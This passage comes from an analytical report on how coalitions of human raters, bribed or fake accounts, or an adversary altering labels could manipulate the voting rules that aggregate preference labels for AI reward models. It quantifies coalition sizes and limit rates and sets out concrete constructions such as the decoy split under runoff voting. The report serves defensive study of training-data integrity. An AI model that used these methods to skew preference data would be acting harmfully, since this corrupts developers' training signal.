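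The same method gives a small coalition a much lower chance of electing the last-place response than of electing the runner-up. The coalition must overcome every other response, so the profile must be close to several boundaries at once. For every positional scoring rule except the one in which raters vote only against a response, the chance is of order (*B*/√*n*)^(*m*−1), once *B* is above some minimum. With three responses, a coalition a tenth the size of √*n* would have a chance of order 1/100 of electing the last-place response, compared with 1/10 for the runner-up.

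### What "of order" hides

Xia's formula is the same for every rule it covers, so, as Durand points out, it cannot be used to compare them. The rules differ in their constants, which the theorem doesn't specify and which Xia warns may be exponentially large in the number of responses. The theorem also holds only above some unspecified pool size.

For positional scoring rules, Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* studies the size of the smallest successful coalition divided by √*n*. Under Impartial Culture, this ratio settles into a fixed distribution as the pool grows. For the Borda count with three responses, this is the distribution of the gap between the largest and second-largest of three independent standard normal draws. For plurality, it is the distribution of that gap multiplied by 1/√3, or about 0.58.

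In a pool of 10,000 raters, the calculated chance that some coalition of at most 10 could succeed is about 8% under the Borda count and 14% under plurality. For coalitions of at most 100, the chances are 66% and 89%. Both rules fit Xia's formula, but Pritchard and Wilson proved that plurality is easier to manipulate than the Borda count at every coalition size.

The Borda count loses its advantage over other scoring rules when there are five or more responses. Pritchard and Wilson found that giving one point to each response in a rater's top half is then safer at every coalition size. They add that Impartial Culture is less convincing when there are many responses, because it assumes they are all about equally popular.

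The 1 in Xia's formula stands for some positive constant, not necessarily certainty. Under anti-plurality, each rater votes against one response, and the response with the fewest votes against it wins. With three responses, this rule is about as vulnerable as plurality to coalitions smaller than √*n*/4, but even very large coalitions can manipulate only about half of its profiles, compared with nearly all profiles under plurality and the Borda count. Under instant-runoff voting with three responses, the probability that a coalition can manipulate the result also stays below 1. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that, in large pools, instant-runoff voting is almost always immune exactly when one response has an above-average share of first places in every subset of responses that contains it.

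Even if a voting rule can rarely be manipulated, a small coalition may be enough when it can. Pritchard and Slinko report a simulation by John Chamberlin with 1,000 voters and three candidates. Chamberlin looked only at profiles in which all four of the rules he tested could be manipulated, about 30% of the total. In those profiles, the smallest successful coalition averaged 15.4 voters under the Borda count, 12.4 under plurality and 5.9 under instant-runoff voting.

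### Fixed number, square root or fixed share

Whether a larger pool helps depends on how the coalition grows with it. The table applies Pritchard and Wilson's formula to the Borda count with three responses. Each entry is the chance that some coalition of at most the given size could change the winner.

| Coalition | 400 raters | 10,000 raters | 1,000,000 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 raters | 66% | 16% | 2% |
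| √*n* raters (20, 100 and 1,000) | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 1% of the pool (4, 100 and 10,000) | 16% | 66% | Over 99% |

The first row applies to a group of friends who all work for the same labelling company, since hiring more strangers doesn't enlarge the group. The last row applies to a political movement or a network of fake accounts that gets through recruitment at a steady rate, so that hiring more raters also brings in more coalition members.

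A coalition that makes up a share ε of the pool has ε*n* members, which exceeds √*n* once *n* exceeds 1/ε². This happens at 400 raters for a 5% share, 10,000 for a 1% share, and a million for a 0.1% share. The coalition's chance of success rises gradually as the pool grows, without a jump at this threshold. A 1% coalition already has a 16% chance in a pool of 400, and it still fails about a third of the time in a pool of 10,000.

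In preference training, *n* is still the number of raters whose labels affect the score. In the earlier example, the coalition supplies 20 of the 50 labels about one country's politics. There √*n* is about 7, so the coalition is much larger than √*n*.

The table also makes large pools look worse for a reward model than they are, because it counts only changes of winner. Suppose every rater compares every pair of three responses and the contest is nearly tied. Each point of Borda lead then corresponds to about 4/(3*n*) in the fitted score. In a pool of 10,000, the average lead of 85 points gives the winner a score advantage of about 0.011, and the model predicts that raters will prefer it to the runner-up 50.3% of the time. A coalition that overturns this lead has reversed the order of two responses with nearly equal scores.

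Twenty misreporting raters shift the score gap by about 0.07 in a pool of 400 and by less than 0.003 in a pool of 10,000. A coalition of 1% of raters shifts it by about 0.013 whatever the size of the pool. Under Impartial Culture, honest score gaps shrink as the pool grows, so this coalition's chance of changing the winner rises towards certainty. A change of winner matters most when developers use only the top-ranked response, as they would when adopting one of several proposed principles.

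### Some coalition, or this coalition

So far the question has been whether a suitable coalition exists anywhere in the pool. A developer worried about one particular group, such as a single contractor's staff, needs the probability for that group alone. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, treat the two cases separately. They consider only whether a group has the power to change the result, not whether its members would prefer the new one.

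The distinction makes a large difference to the numbers. Return to the Borda count with three responses and 10,000 raters, where A leads and B is second:

- If an organiser can search the whole pool for 100 raters with useful rankings, their misreports close a lead of 100 points. That is enough about 66% of the time.
- If the 100 raters are a group fixed in advance, Impartial Culture makes their rankings random. Only about 33 of them can help B and would want to, so they close about 33 points, which is enough roughly 26% of the time.
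- If all 100 follow orders whatever their own preferences, they can all submit B, C, A. Their honest ballots would have roughly cancelled out between A and B, so this shifts the gap by about 200 points and succeeds about 93% of the time.

The last group is not a coalition as most of these theorems define it, because many of its members end up with a result they like less. But it fairly describes bribed raters or one person running 100 accounts, so a manipulability rate can understate the danger from bought or fake raters.

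Mossel and colleagues proved that even a group fixed in advance can elect any response it likes, with probability close to 1, if its size is a large enough multiple of √*n*. They assume that the rule treats all raters alike, that raters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, that every ranking has some minimum probability and that every response has a real chance of winning. Their formula for a sufficient multiple is very conservative. For three responses under Impartial Culture and a 90% chance of success, it gives about 386. That would require 38,600 members in a pool of 10,000, so the guarantee applies only to pools of at least about 149,000. The Borda example shows that a far smaller group can be enough to elect the runner-up.

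Mossel and colleagues also show that, for a class of rules that includes almost all the common ones, the group's chance of success rises smoothly as its size goes from a small multiple of √*n* to a large one. The chance is never exactly 0 or 1 in the limit, so no size just below √*n* is safe. Computer scientists often find the hardest instances of a problem where its behaviour changes abruptly. Mossel and colleagues argue that the gradual change here suggests that working out how to manipulate a vote may not be difficult in practice, so developers should not count on the difficulty of the calculation to protect them.

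A coalition's lack of information may be better protection. The √*n* results assume, as is usual, that a coalition knows every other ballot, and Baharad and Neeman acknowledge that uncertainty makes success less likely than their bound implies. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about the other ballots. Such a coalition can only compare the results that are possible if it votes honestly with those that are possible if it misreports. A misreport is an "obvious" manipulation if it rules out a result that every member ranks below all those still possible, or makes possible a result that every member ranks above all those possible under honest voting.

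For any rule that always elects a response ranked first by more than half the raters, they proved that no coalition smaller than half the pool has an obvious manipulation. If the raters outside the coalition are a majority, they can elect any response by all ranking it first, so every result remains possible whatever the coalition does. This covers plurality, instant-runoff voting and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. It doesn't cover the Borda count, which can pass over a majority's favourite, but the same reasoning protects Borda against smaller coalitions. With three responses, the raters outside the coalition can elect any response as long as the coalition has less than three sevenths of the pool.

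In a pool of 10,000, a fully informed coalition may need about 100 members, while one with no information has no obvious manipulation under plurality if it has fewer than 5,000. Real coalitions fall between these two cases. A group that has seen an opinion poll, or that can query the current model to see which answers it favours, knows a good deal about the likely leaders. Arribillaga and colleagues show only that misreporting isn't a guaranteed improvement of this particular kind, so it could still be worthwhile for such a group.

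### When someone can alter ballots first

Xia also considers pools in which an adversary sees all the ballots and may change up to a share ψ of them before the coalition acts. The calculation takes the worst case over a set of possible distributions for each rater's ranking. If these distributions can be mixed to give the uniform distribution, as they trivially can under Impartial Culture, then for the same rules and any ψ above zero, the chance that a coalition can succeed no longer tends to zero as the pool grows, even if the coalition is a single rater.

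The explanation is again that a fixed share of the ballots grows faster than √*n*. In a pool of a million, altering 0.1% of the ballots changes 1,000 of them, which is already √*n*. Xia remarks that the adversary is in effect doing the coalition's work, because it uses these changes to bring the two leaders almost level, and a single rater can then change the winner.

The theorem describes a worst case, and not every pool with some bad data fits it. Raters who click at random do not aim for a tie, and their errors mostly cancel out. The theorem's assumptions are much closer to being met when an attacker has rewritten a batch of labels, or controls fake accounts and can see the other answers.

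A coalition also needs more raters when honest raters clearly favor one response. Suppose that under plurality A's expected lead over B is 5% of the pool, and every other response is further behind. Each altered ballot can reduce the lead by two votes, so altering 2% of the ballots still leaves A ahead by about 1% of the pool. The chance that a coalition of order √*n* could close this remaining gap falls exponentially as the pool grows. If the adversary can alter 3% of the ballots, it can produce a tie, and adding more raters no longer protects A.

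## What the limits say when a coalition may be any size

A coalition of any size can include every rater who would gain from a different winner. Under Impartial Culture, adding raters then gives no lasting protection, because the number of possible members grows with the pool. As the pool grows, it becomes almost certain that some coalition could succeed under most of the rules theorists have analysed. Instant-runoff voting resists coalitions better, but it loses most of its advantage when there are many responses.

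The usual measure is a rule's limit manipulability rate, the value its manipulability rate under Impartial Culture approaches as *n* grows and the number of responses stays fixed. With a limit of 0, a large enough pool would almost always be safe, even if everyone who stood to gain joined the coalition, whereas with a limit of 1 it would almost never be safe.

### Why most rules have a limit of 1

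Under plurality with *n* raters and *m* responses, the winner has about *n*/*m* first places. About *n*/2 raters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all list that rival first, it has about *n*/2 first places, and the winner's total stays the same because none of them had listed the winner first. With three or more responses, *n*/2 is larger than *n*/*m*, so the rival wins. Durand's 2025 paper compares the coalition's size with the winner's score in the same way.

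With three responses and 10,000 raters, the coalition has about 5,000 members and the winner has about 3,333 first places. For two responses picked in advance, the difference averages 1,667 with a standard deviation of about 90, so random variation almost never eliminates it. With 100 raters, the difference averages 17 with a standard deviation of 9, so the coalition is sometimes too small. Plurality's rate therefore rises toward 1 as raters are added. When there are only two responses, the rate is 0 because the raters who prefer the loser are a minority.

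Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, studied this limit for several common rules. According to de Panafieu and colleagues' summary, the limit is 1 for every positional scoring rule except Veto, called anti-plurality above. Under the Borda count, for example, with three responses and 10,000 raters, each response starts with about 10,000 points. If everyone who prefers B to A submits the ranking B, C, A, then B rises to about 11,667 points, C stays near 10,000 and A falls to about 8,333.

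Kim and Roush's result also covers Maximin, which scores each response by its worst head-to-head result and elects the response with the highest score. Suppose the same half of the pool submits the ranking B, C, A. Only the raters who honestly put A above both B and C, a third of the pool, now support A against C. B's worst result is against A, where it keeps its honest support of about half the pool, so B wins. Durand's 2026 paper uses this reasoning to work out when Maximin is safe.

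Copeland matters here because majority labels lead to it, though it is not on the list. By a similar count, its limit is 1 when there are at least five responses. The coalition again ranks B first and A last, and its members vary the order of the other responses so that those win about equally often against one another. With five responses, B beats at least three others, A beats at most one, and C, D and E beat two each. With three or four responses, the same plan can end in a tie, so the result depends on how the rule breaks ties.

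Durand points out that many rules have a limit of 1, so the limit cannot show which of them is safer. Comparing them requires a finer measure, such as the size of the smallest successful coalition, or a model in which raters tend to have similar preferences.

### Kim and Roush's two exceptions

Under Veto, where each rater votes against one response, a coalition working for B cannot remove any of the votes against B, because the raters who cast them like B least and have no reason to join. The coalition can only move votes between the other responses. With three responses, B can win only if at most a third of all votes are against it, since otherwise A or C would have fewer votes against it than B.

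So the coalition usually succeeds if the runner-up has fewer votes against it than average, and fails if the runner-up has more. With three responses, each happens half the time, so even very large coalitions can manipulate only about half of Veto's profiles. With four responses, Pritchard and Wilson's formula gives a limit of about 82%. They found that Veto's advantage over plurality is almost imperceptible by six responses.

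The other exception is now called the Kim–Roush rule. In each round, it removes every response that raters rank last more often than average, until one remains. Like Veto, it loses its advantage when raters lean towards the same ranking. The two are then the most vulnerable of the standard rules.

Kim and Roush also asked how low the limit can go for rules that treat all raters alike and all responses alike. For three responses, they proved that the largest achievable share of non-manipulable profiles is strictly between 0 and 1, so no such rule can bring the limit rate down to 0. De Panafieu and colleagues say that little is known about the lowest achievable rate, and they leave open whether instant-runoff voting reaches it.

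### Plurality with Runoff and the decoy

Plurality with Runoff keeps the two responses with the most first places, then elects whichever of them a majority prefers. With three responses, it is the same as instant-runoff voting, and theorists have known since 1999 that its limit rate in this case is below 1. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that the limit rate is 1 with four or more responses.

Their proof has the coalition split its votes. Suppose A wins honestly, and everyone who prefers B to A joins a coalition for B. If A reaches the runoff against B, A will usually win, because the raters who prefer A keep voting for it. The coalition therefore has to keep A out of the runoff by promoting a decoy, C, that B can beat. Here is how it works with 10,000 raters and four responses, if 70% of the coalition lists B first and 30% lists C first:

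| Response | First places from outside the coalition | First places from the coalition | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the honest winner | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| B, the coalition's choice | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| C, the decoy | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,750 |
| D | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |

B and C reach the runoff. About 1,667 raters outside the coalition prefer B to C. Their votes and the coalition's 3,500 give B about 5,167 votes to C's 4,833.

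More than two thirds of the coalition must list B first, or B will lose the runoff to the decoy. More than one *m*th must list C first, or A will stay ahead of C. With four responses, these minimums are 67% and 25%, which total 92% of the coalition, so a split can meet both. With three, they are 67% and 33%, which together take up the whole coalition, so small random differences in the honest rankings decide whether it can succeed.

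### The Super Condorcet Winner

Instant-runoff voting avoids this weakness because it removes only the response with the fewest first places in each round, and a response with more first places than average can never have the fewest. Such a response can still miss the top two of four, as A does if the coalition promotes B and C at D's expense.

Durand's 2025 paper used this observation to define a Super Condorcet Winner, a response that has more than an average share of first places in every subset of responses that contains it. Each rater's first place in a subset goes to the response they rank highest among those in the subset. An average share is a half in a subset of two, a third in a subset of three, and so on. Every Super Condorcet Winner is also a Condorcet winner, because the subsets of two are the head-to-head comparisons.

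Suppose A is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition wants to elect B. The argument that it must fail has three steps:

1. The rule has to remove A in some round in which B is still present.
2. The raters who rank A above everything left in that round prefer A to B. None of them belongs to the coalition, so their ballots still count for A.
3. These raters alone give A more than an average share of first places, so A cannot have the fewest and the rule cannot remove it.

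In the first profile of 100 raters, 40 rank A, B, C, another 35 rank B, A, C, and 25 rank C, B, A. B is the Condorcet winner, and it is also a Super Condorcet Winner because its 35 first places are just above a third. This is why A's supporters could not get B removed.

A small change in the votes can remove B's protection. Suppose three of B's supporters rank A, B, C instead. B is still the Condorcet winner and still beats A by 57 to 43 after the rule removes C, but B now has only 32 first places. If eight of A's 43 supporters list C first, A has 35 first places, C has 33 and B has 32. The rule then removes B, B's ballots go to A, and A beats C by 67 to 33.

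A profile without a Super Condorcet Winner can still be safe, but under Impartial Culture the probability of this approaches zero as the pool grows. De Panafieu and colleagues proved this by constructing the manipulation. If the winner, A, is not a Super Condorcet Winner, there is some subset of responses in which A's share of first places is no more than average. One group of raters moves the responses outside this subset down their ballots, so the rule removes them first. A second group redistributes first places within the subset until every other response in it has more than A. The raters in both groups rank A last on their true ballots, so they prefer any other winner.

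This plan works only if enough raters have suitable rankings. In a large enough pool under Impartial Culture they do, because each of the *m*! possible rankings has about *n*/*m*! holders. A must also be far enough below average for the coalition to succeed by moving whole votes. If only two of B's supporters had switched in the example, B would have had 33 first places. The other 67 raters could not have given A and C at least 34 each, so the coalition could have done no better than a tie for last place. The probability of such a near miss is at most of order 1/√*n*, so it tends to zero as the pool grows.

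### The rate for three responses

Finding the limit for instant-runoff voting therefore means finding the chance that a Super Condorcet Winner exists. With three responses, A is a Super Condorcet Winner if more than half of raters prefer it to B, more than half prefer it to C, and more than a third list it first. In a large pool under Impartial Culture, each of these counts is approximately normal and centred on its threshold, so A meets each condition about half the time. A rater who helps A meet one condition tends to help it meet the others, so the probability that A meets all three is higher than the 1/8 it would be if the conditions were independent.

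Suppose one test compares A with a set of opponents *S*, and another compares it with a set *T*. For a single random rater, de Panafieu and colleagues give the covariance between ranking A above everything in *S* and ranking it above everything in *T* as

1/(|*S* ∪ *T*| + 1) − 1/(|*S*| + 1) × 1/(|*T*| + 1)

where |*S*| is the number of responses in *S*. The first term is the chance that a random ranking puts A above everything in both sets. The second is what that chance would be if the two events were independent. For three responses this gives:

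| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of "A above B", and of "A above C" | 1/2 − 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Variance of "A first" | 1/3 − 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Covariance of "A above B" and "A above C" | 1/3 − 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Covariance of "A first" with either of the others | 1/3 − 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The correlation between the two head-to-head tests is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. The correlation between "A first" and either head-to-head test is (1/6)/√(1/4 × 2/9) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

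A standard formula gives the probability that three normal variables with these correlations are all above their averages:

1/8 + [arcsin(1/3) + arcsin(1/√2) + arcsin(1/√2)] / 4π ≈ 0.125 + 1.911/12.566 ≈ 0.277

Each of the three responses has probability 0.277 of being the Super Condorcet Winner, and at most one can be, so the probability that one exists is 3 × 0.277 = 0.831. The limit manipulability rate of instant-runoff voting with three responses is therefore about 1 − 0.831 = 0.169.

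That 16.9% consists of the roughly 8.8% of profiles that have no Condorcet winner and the 8.1% that have one but in which no more than a third of raters list it first. Maximin always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, yet its limit is 1, so requiring a rule to elect Condorcet winners does not solve the problem.

### What happens with more responses

For four or more responses, the same approach requires an integral over one variable for each set of opponents. There are seven such sets with four responses, and 8,191 with fourteen. De Panafieu and colleagues evaluated the integrals numerically, to within about 0.2 percentage points, and found that their simulations agreed closely with the results:

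| Responses | Instant-runoff voting | Plurality with Runoff | Plurality and Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |

They also proved that the limit for instant-runoff voting stays below 100% for any fixed number of responses but tends to 100% as responses are added. With many responses, even an ordinary Condorcet winner is unlikely under Impartial Culture, and a Super Condorcet Winner must pass many more tests. The same limits hold for Exhaustive Ballot, a version in which raters vote again after each response is removed.

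The choice of rule therefore matters most for short lists. With three responses, instant-runoff voting is safe in about five profiles out of six, while a coalition can almost always overturn a plurality or Borda result. With ten responses, instant-runoff voting is safe in only about one profile in eight. Cutting a list from ten responses to four lowers the limit for instant-runoff voting from 88% to 35%, whereas recruiting more raters does not change it. Cutting the list helps only if a coalition cannot manipulate the cut itself.

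The figures for long lists of responses apply to very large pools. The proof's construction requires several raters for each possible ranking, and fourteen responses have about 87 billion rankings, so no real pool will be large enough. At any pool size, the chance that no Super Condorcet Winner exists is an upper bound on the manipulability rate of instant-runoff voting, but the true rate could be lower with many responses and a realistic number of raters.

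### How large the coalition has to be

*The Impact of a Coalition* shows that the chance of success falls to zero for a coalition of fixed size as the number of raters, *n*, grows. This is consistent with a limit of 1 for coalitions of any size, because those coalitions can grow with *n*. Once the permitted size is much larger than √*n*, the chance of success approaches the limit manipulability rate, which is 1 for plurality and about 0.169 for instant-runoff voting with three responses.

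A coalition also needs far fewer than half the raters. The plurality argument uses all *n*/2 raters who prefer the rival because this keeps the proof short. By Pritchard and Wilson's formula, a coalition of 2√*n* raters, or 200 out of 10,000, is enough in over 99% of plurality profiles with three responses.

For instant-runoff voting, de Panafieu and colleagues' construction uses a coalition of order *n*^δ raters, for any δ above 1/2. In a pool of a million, √*n* is 1,000 and *n*^0.55 is about 2,000. The proof multiplies this by a constant that rises steeply with the number of responses, but the coalition's share of the pool still shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. As before, this is because the responses' first-place counts tend to be close. With three responses and 10,000 raters, each count typically falls within about 47 of the average, so moving a few dozen ballots is often enough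 to push the winner into last place.

### Whether such a coalition could coordinate

De Panafieu and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale coordination may be difficult. The limit rate doesn't account for this difficulty, which also differs between rules. Under plurality, the whole coalition can follow one instruction, to list B first. Durand calls this unison manipulation and notes that it is generally not enough under a two-round system. In the runoff example, the coalition needs between 67% and 75% of its members to list B first. At 60%, B and the decoy reach the runoff and the decoy wins, which some members may like less than the honest result. At 80%, the decoy finishes behind A, and A beats B in the runoff. No one would have to assign roles, because each member could list B first with probability 0.7. In a coalition of 5,000, the split would almost certainly fall within the required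 range. But members would still have to know the range, and enough of them would have to take part.

De Panafieu and colleagues reply by interpreting the rate after the vote, as a measure of regret. Durand's thesis develops the point with the slogan that manipulation (the act of voting strategically) is good and manipulability (the fact that it could work) is bad.

The argument rests on the idea of a strong Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots from which no group can deviate and get a result that all its members prefer. If a profile is not manipulable, honest ballots already form such an equilibrium, so raters do not need polls, calculations or allies. If it is manipulable, raters who have them gain power over raters who answer honestly, and whoever publishes the polls gains power over both groups. On this view, difficulty in coordinating is part of the harm, because it leaves the result to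 whichever group happens to be organised.

This reply works well for a public vote on principles, where participants see the result and may stop trusting the process if voting honestly hurt them. It is weaker for paid annotators, who rarely learn how their labels affected the model and so have little reason to regret answering honestly.

### Whether the calculation is too hard

Computational difficulty might also protect against manipulation. Deciding whether an instant-runoff result is manipulable, by one rater or by a coalition, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problem grows. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, the best exact algorithm for coalitions takes time proportional to *m*! × *n*. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Van der Straeten and colleagues suggesting that the effort of working out an advantageous ballot can deter people from voting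 strategically under instant-runoff voting.

This protection grows with the number of responses. With 10,000 raters and five responses, *m*! × *n* is 1.2 million, which is trivial for a computer. With ten responses it is about 36 billion, which is still manageable, and with twenty it is about 2 × 10²², which is out of reach. The protection is therefore weakest for short lists, where instant-runoff voting has its largest advantage. The experiment is also weak evidence about organised groups, since one organiser with a computer can do the calculation for everybody.

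NP-completeness also describes the hardest cases, which do not include the profiles that Impartial Culture generates in large pools. The proof that instant-runoff voting is manipulable without a Super Condorcet Winner provides a method for manipulating it. An organiser who knows the ballots can check every subset of responses that contains the winner (15 subsets with five responses, 511 with ten). If the winner falls far enough below average in one of them, and enough raters hold the right rankings, the method shows which ballots to change.

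Durand goes further and argues that difficulty of manipulation is not a virtue at all. In the thesis's example, 25 voters choose among 26 candidates named *a* to *z*. Every voter likes *z* best, then *y*, and so on down to *a*. Under Veto, with ties broken alphabetically, they all vote against *a*, and *b* wins, although everyone ranks it second to last. To elect *z*, they must spread their votes so that each of the other 25 candidates gets exactly one vote against it, which requires 24 of the 25 voters to vote strategically. This manipulation is very hard to carry out, and the difficulty only keeps the voters from electing the candidate they all prefer.

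The thesis uses approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, as a contrasting case. Voters can often manipulate it, but a voter who knows the two front-runners from a poll has a simple and effective strategy. If voters follow that strategy, they elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

Durand's argument is strongest when raters have authority to decide and any group of them may legitimately pursue its own preferences. If developers pay raters to apply guidelines, there is no reason to think a coalition's preferred result is better than the result of honest reporting, and anything that makes misreporting harder is useful. Even then, the difficulty of calculating how to misreport successfully is a poor safeguard when the list has only three to ten responses.

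## Where real raters depart from Impartial Culture

The large-pool results so far mostly assume Impartial Culture, under which raters choose independently, every ranking is equally likely, each rater has a complete and stable ranking, and everyone ranks the same fixed list of responses. Real raters violate all four assumptions. When raters tend to agree, the leading response usually has a larger margin under honest voting, which protects against small coalitions. But raters who think alike can also form blocs, which act as large coalitions without any recruiting.

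### What correlation does to a lead

In the earlier Borda example with three responses, each rater's score gap between A and B has a variance of 2. With 10,000 independent raters, the total gap has a standard deviation of 141 points. Now suppose that any two raters' gaps have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of raters. If each rater's gap has variance *v*, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs and each adds ρ*v*, so

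variance of the total = *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v* = *nv* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 raters and ρ = 0.05, the bracket is about 501, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √501 ≈ 22.4, from 141 to about 3,165 points. The typical lead now grows in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*, because shared differences of opinion add up while independent ones mostly cancel out.

Dividing *n* by the bracket gives the number of independent raters who would carry the same information. Here that is 10,000/501, or about 20. Adding raters brings this number closer to 1/ρ but never past it, so a million raters with the same correlation also carry only as much information as about 20 independent raters.

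Small coalitions can change the result much less often when raters are correlated. If the total gap is roughly normally distributed, a coalition that can close 100 points can reverse A and B about 52% of the time when raters are independent, but only 2.5% of the time when ρ = 0.05. To reverse them 52% of the time at that correlation, it would have to close about 2,240 points.

The average correlation doesn't show which raters agree with each other. A value of 0.05 could come from a weak influence on the whole pool or from a few tight groups. Suppose the 10,000 raters include a group of 1,600 and a group of 1,500, each group's members always rank alike, and everyone else is independent. The average correlation across all pairs of raters is 0.16² + 0.15², or about 0.05. If the first group ranks A, B, C and the second ranks B, A, C, their ballots nearly cancel, and A leads B by only about 100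 points on average. The second group can gain B 1,500 points on A by moving A to last place, so it can easily elect B.

A bloc has a reason to do this only if it is losing. If the group of 1,500 were the only bloc, B would almost always win on honest ballots, so the group would have nothing to gain.

### Impartial Anonymous Culture

The best-known model with correlated raters is Impartial Anonymous Culture. It describes a rater pool only by how many raters hold each ranking, and it treats every possible set of counts as equally likely. With two raters and two responses, A and B, there are three possible sets of counts: both raters prefer A, both prefer B, or they split. Each has probability one third, so the raters agree two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under Impartial Culture.

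With three responses, the second rater in effect copies the first with probability 1/7 and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The correlation between any two raters' score gaps is therefore 1/7, and the typical Borda gap between two responses in a pool of 10,000 raters is about 5,350 points.

Slinko proved in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* that under this model, the chance that some *B* raters could change the winner is at most a constant times *B*/*n*. The constant depends on the rule and the number of responses. The result covers all positional scoring rules and rules that remove responses in stages by score, such as instant-runoff voting.

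A coalition can change the winner only if the gap between two scores is small enough, and the number of such gaps is proportional to *B*. Slinko shows that each such gap occurs in at most a fraction *c*/*n* of the possible sets of counts, where *c* is a constant, so together they occur in at most a fraction proportional to *B*/*n*. Under Impartial Culture, gaps concentrate in a range of width √*n*, so each one is more likely and the bound is proportional to *B*/√*n*.

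| Coalition | Chance of success under Impartial Culture | Under Impartial Anonymous Culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of raters | Falls like 1/√*n* | Falls at least as fast as 1/*n* |
| √*n* raters | Stays roughly level | Falls at least as fast as 1/√*n* |
| Fixed share of the pool | Rises to the rule's limit rate | Never exceeds a constant times the share |

The two models differ most in the last row. Under Impartial Culture, adding raters helps a coalition that makes up 1% of the pool, but under Impartial Anonymous Culture its chance of success stays below a fixed bound, however many raters are added. Slinko concludes that a coalition must include a fraction of the whole society, because close results are rarer when people are more alike.

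Slinko cites calculations of the exact rate of successful manipulation by a single rater in large pools, with three responses. With *n* raters, the chance is about 25/(12*n*) under the Borda count and 5/(4*n*) under the Copeland rule. In a pool of 10,000, that is about 0.02% for Borda and 0.01% for Copeland.

If the coalition may be any size, the limits with three responses are 29% for plurality, 19% for Copeland and roughly 50% for the Borda count. The Borda count therefore looks worse than plurality here. Under Impartial Culture, however, both have a limit of 100%, and Pritchard and Wilson found the Borda count safer at every coalition size.

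The correlation of 1/7 comes from treating all sets of counts as equally likely, not from data about raters. It drops to 1/25 with four responses and 1/121 with five, and there is no obvious reason why adding one response to a list should make raters so much less alike. The model's exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, and the contrast between *B*/√*n* and *B*/*n* matters more.

### How much human raters agree

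Agreement rates give a rough estimate of how correlated real raters' choices are. Under Impartial Culture, two raters comparing the same two responses prefer the same one half the time. If real raters agree on a share *a* of comparisons, and neither position on the screen has an advantage, the correlation between their choices is 2*a* − 1.

In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human annotators, and gives a range of 60–75% for comparison. Its AI annotators agreed more than 90% of the time.

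| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied correlation | Split on every pair that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu's participants and existing labels | 56.1% | 0.12 | 67 to 33 |
| The dataset's researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.26 | 75 to 25 |
| Human annotators in *TaP* | Nearly 80% | Nearly 0.6 | 89 to 11 |
| AI annotators in *TaP* | Over 90% | Over 0.8 | 95 to 5 |

Even the lowest figure implies more correlation than the 0.05 in the example above. If opinion on a pair divides 75 to 25, a quarter of the raters would have to switch sides to overturn it. But the last column assumes that opinion divides the same way on every pair. In practice the split varies from pair to pair, and a coalition can target the pairs where opinion is evenly divided.

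*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives another estimate, using datasets in which 100 people labelled each item. The annotators drew inferences from short texts, a task with better and worse answers rather than a matter of taste. Ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. Because the method treats annotators as interchangeable, it captures the effect of many people finding the same items hard, but misses groups of annotators who tend to make the same mistakes.

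None of these figures shows why raters agree. One answer may be better, or the raters may share guidelines, an employer or an AI tool. Screening raters for agreement with the developers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also raises agreement by selection alone. The cause matters for security because an outsider can't easily change agreement that arises from one answer being better, but someone who rewrites shared guidelines can influence every rater at once.

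If 30% of raters pasted each comparison into the same AI model and copied its answer, the average correlation between raters would be at least 0.3², or 0.09, even if everyone else were independent. A pool of any size would then be worth no more than about 11 independent raters.

### AI raters

Developers also use language models as raters, and their errors are the extreme case of correlation. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two responses, the correlation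 was 0.44, and the nine models were equivalent to two independent ones.

Other panels show the same pattern:

| Panel | Number of raters | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models and prompts labelling shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models on RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
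| Three leading models from different companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

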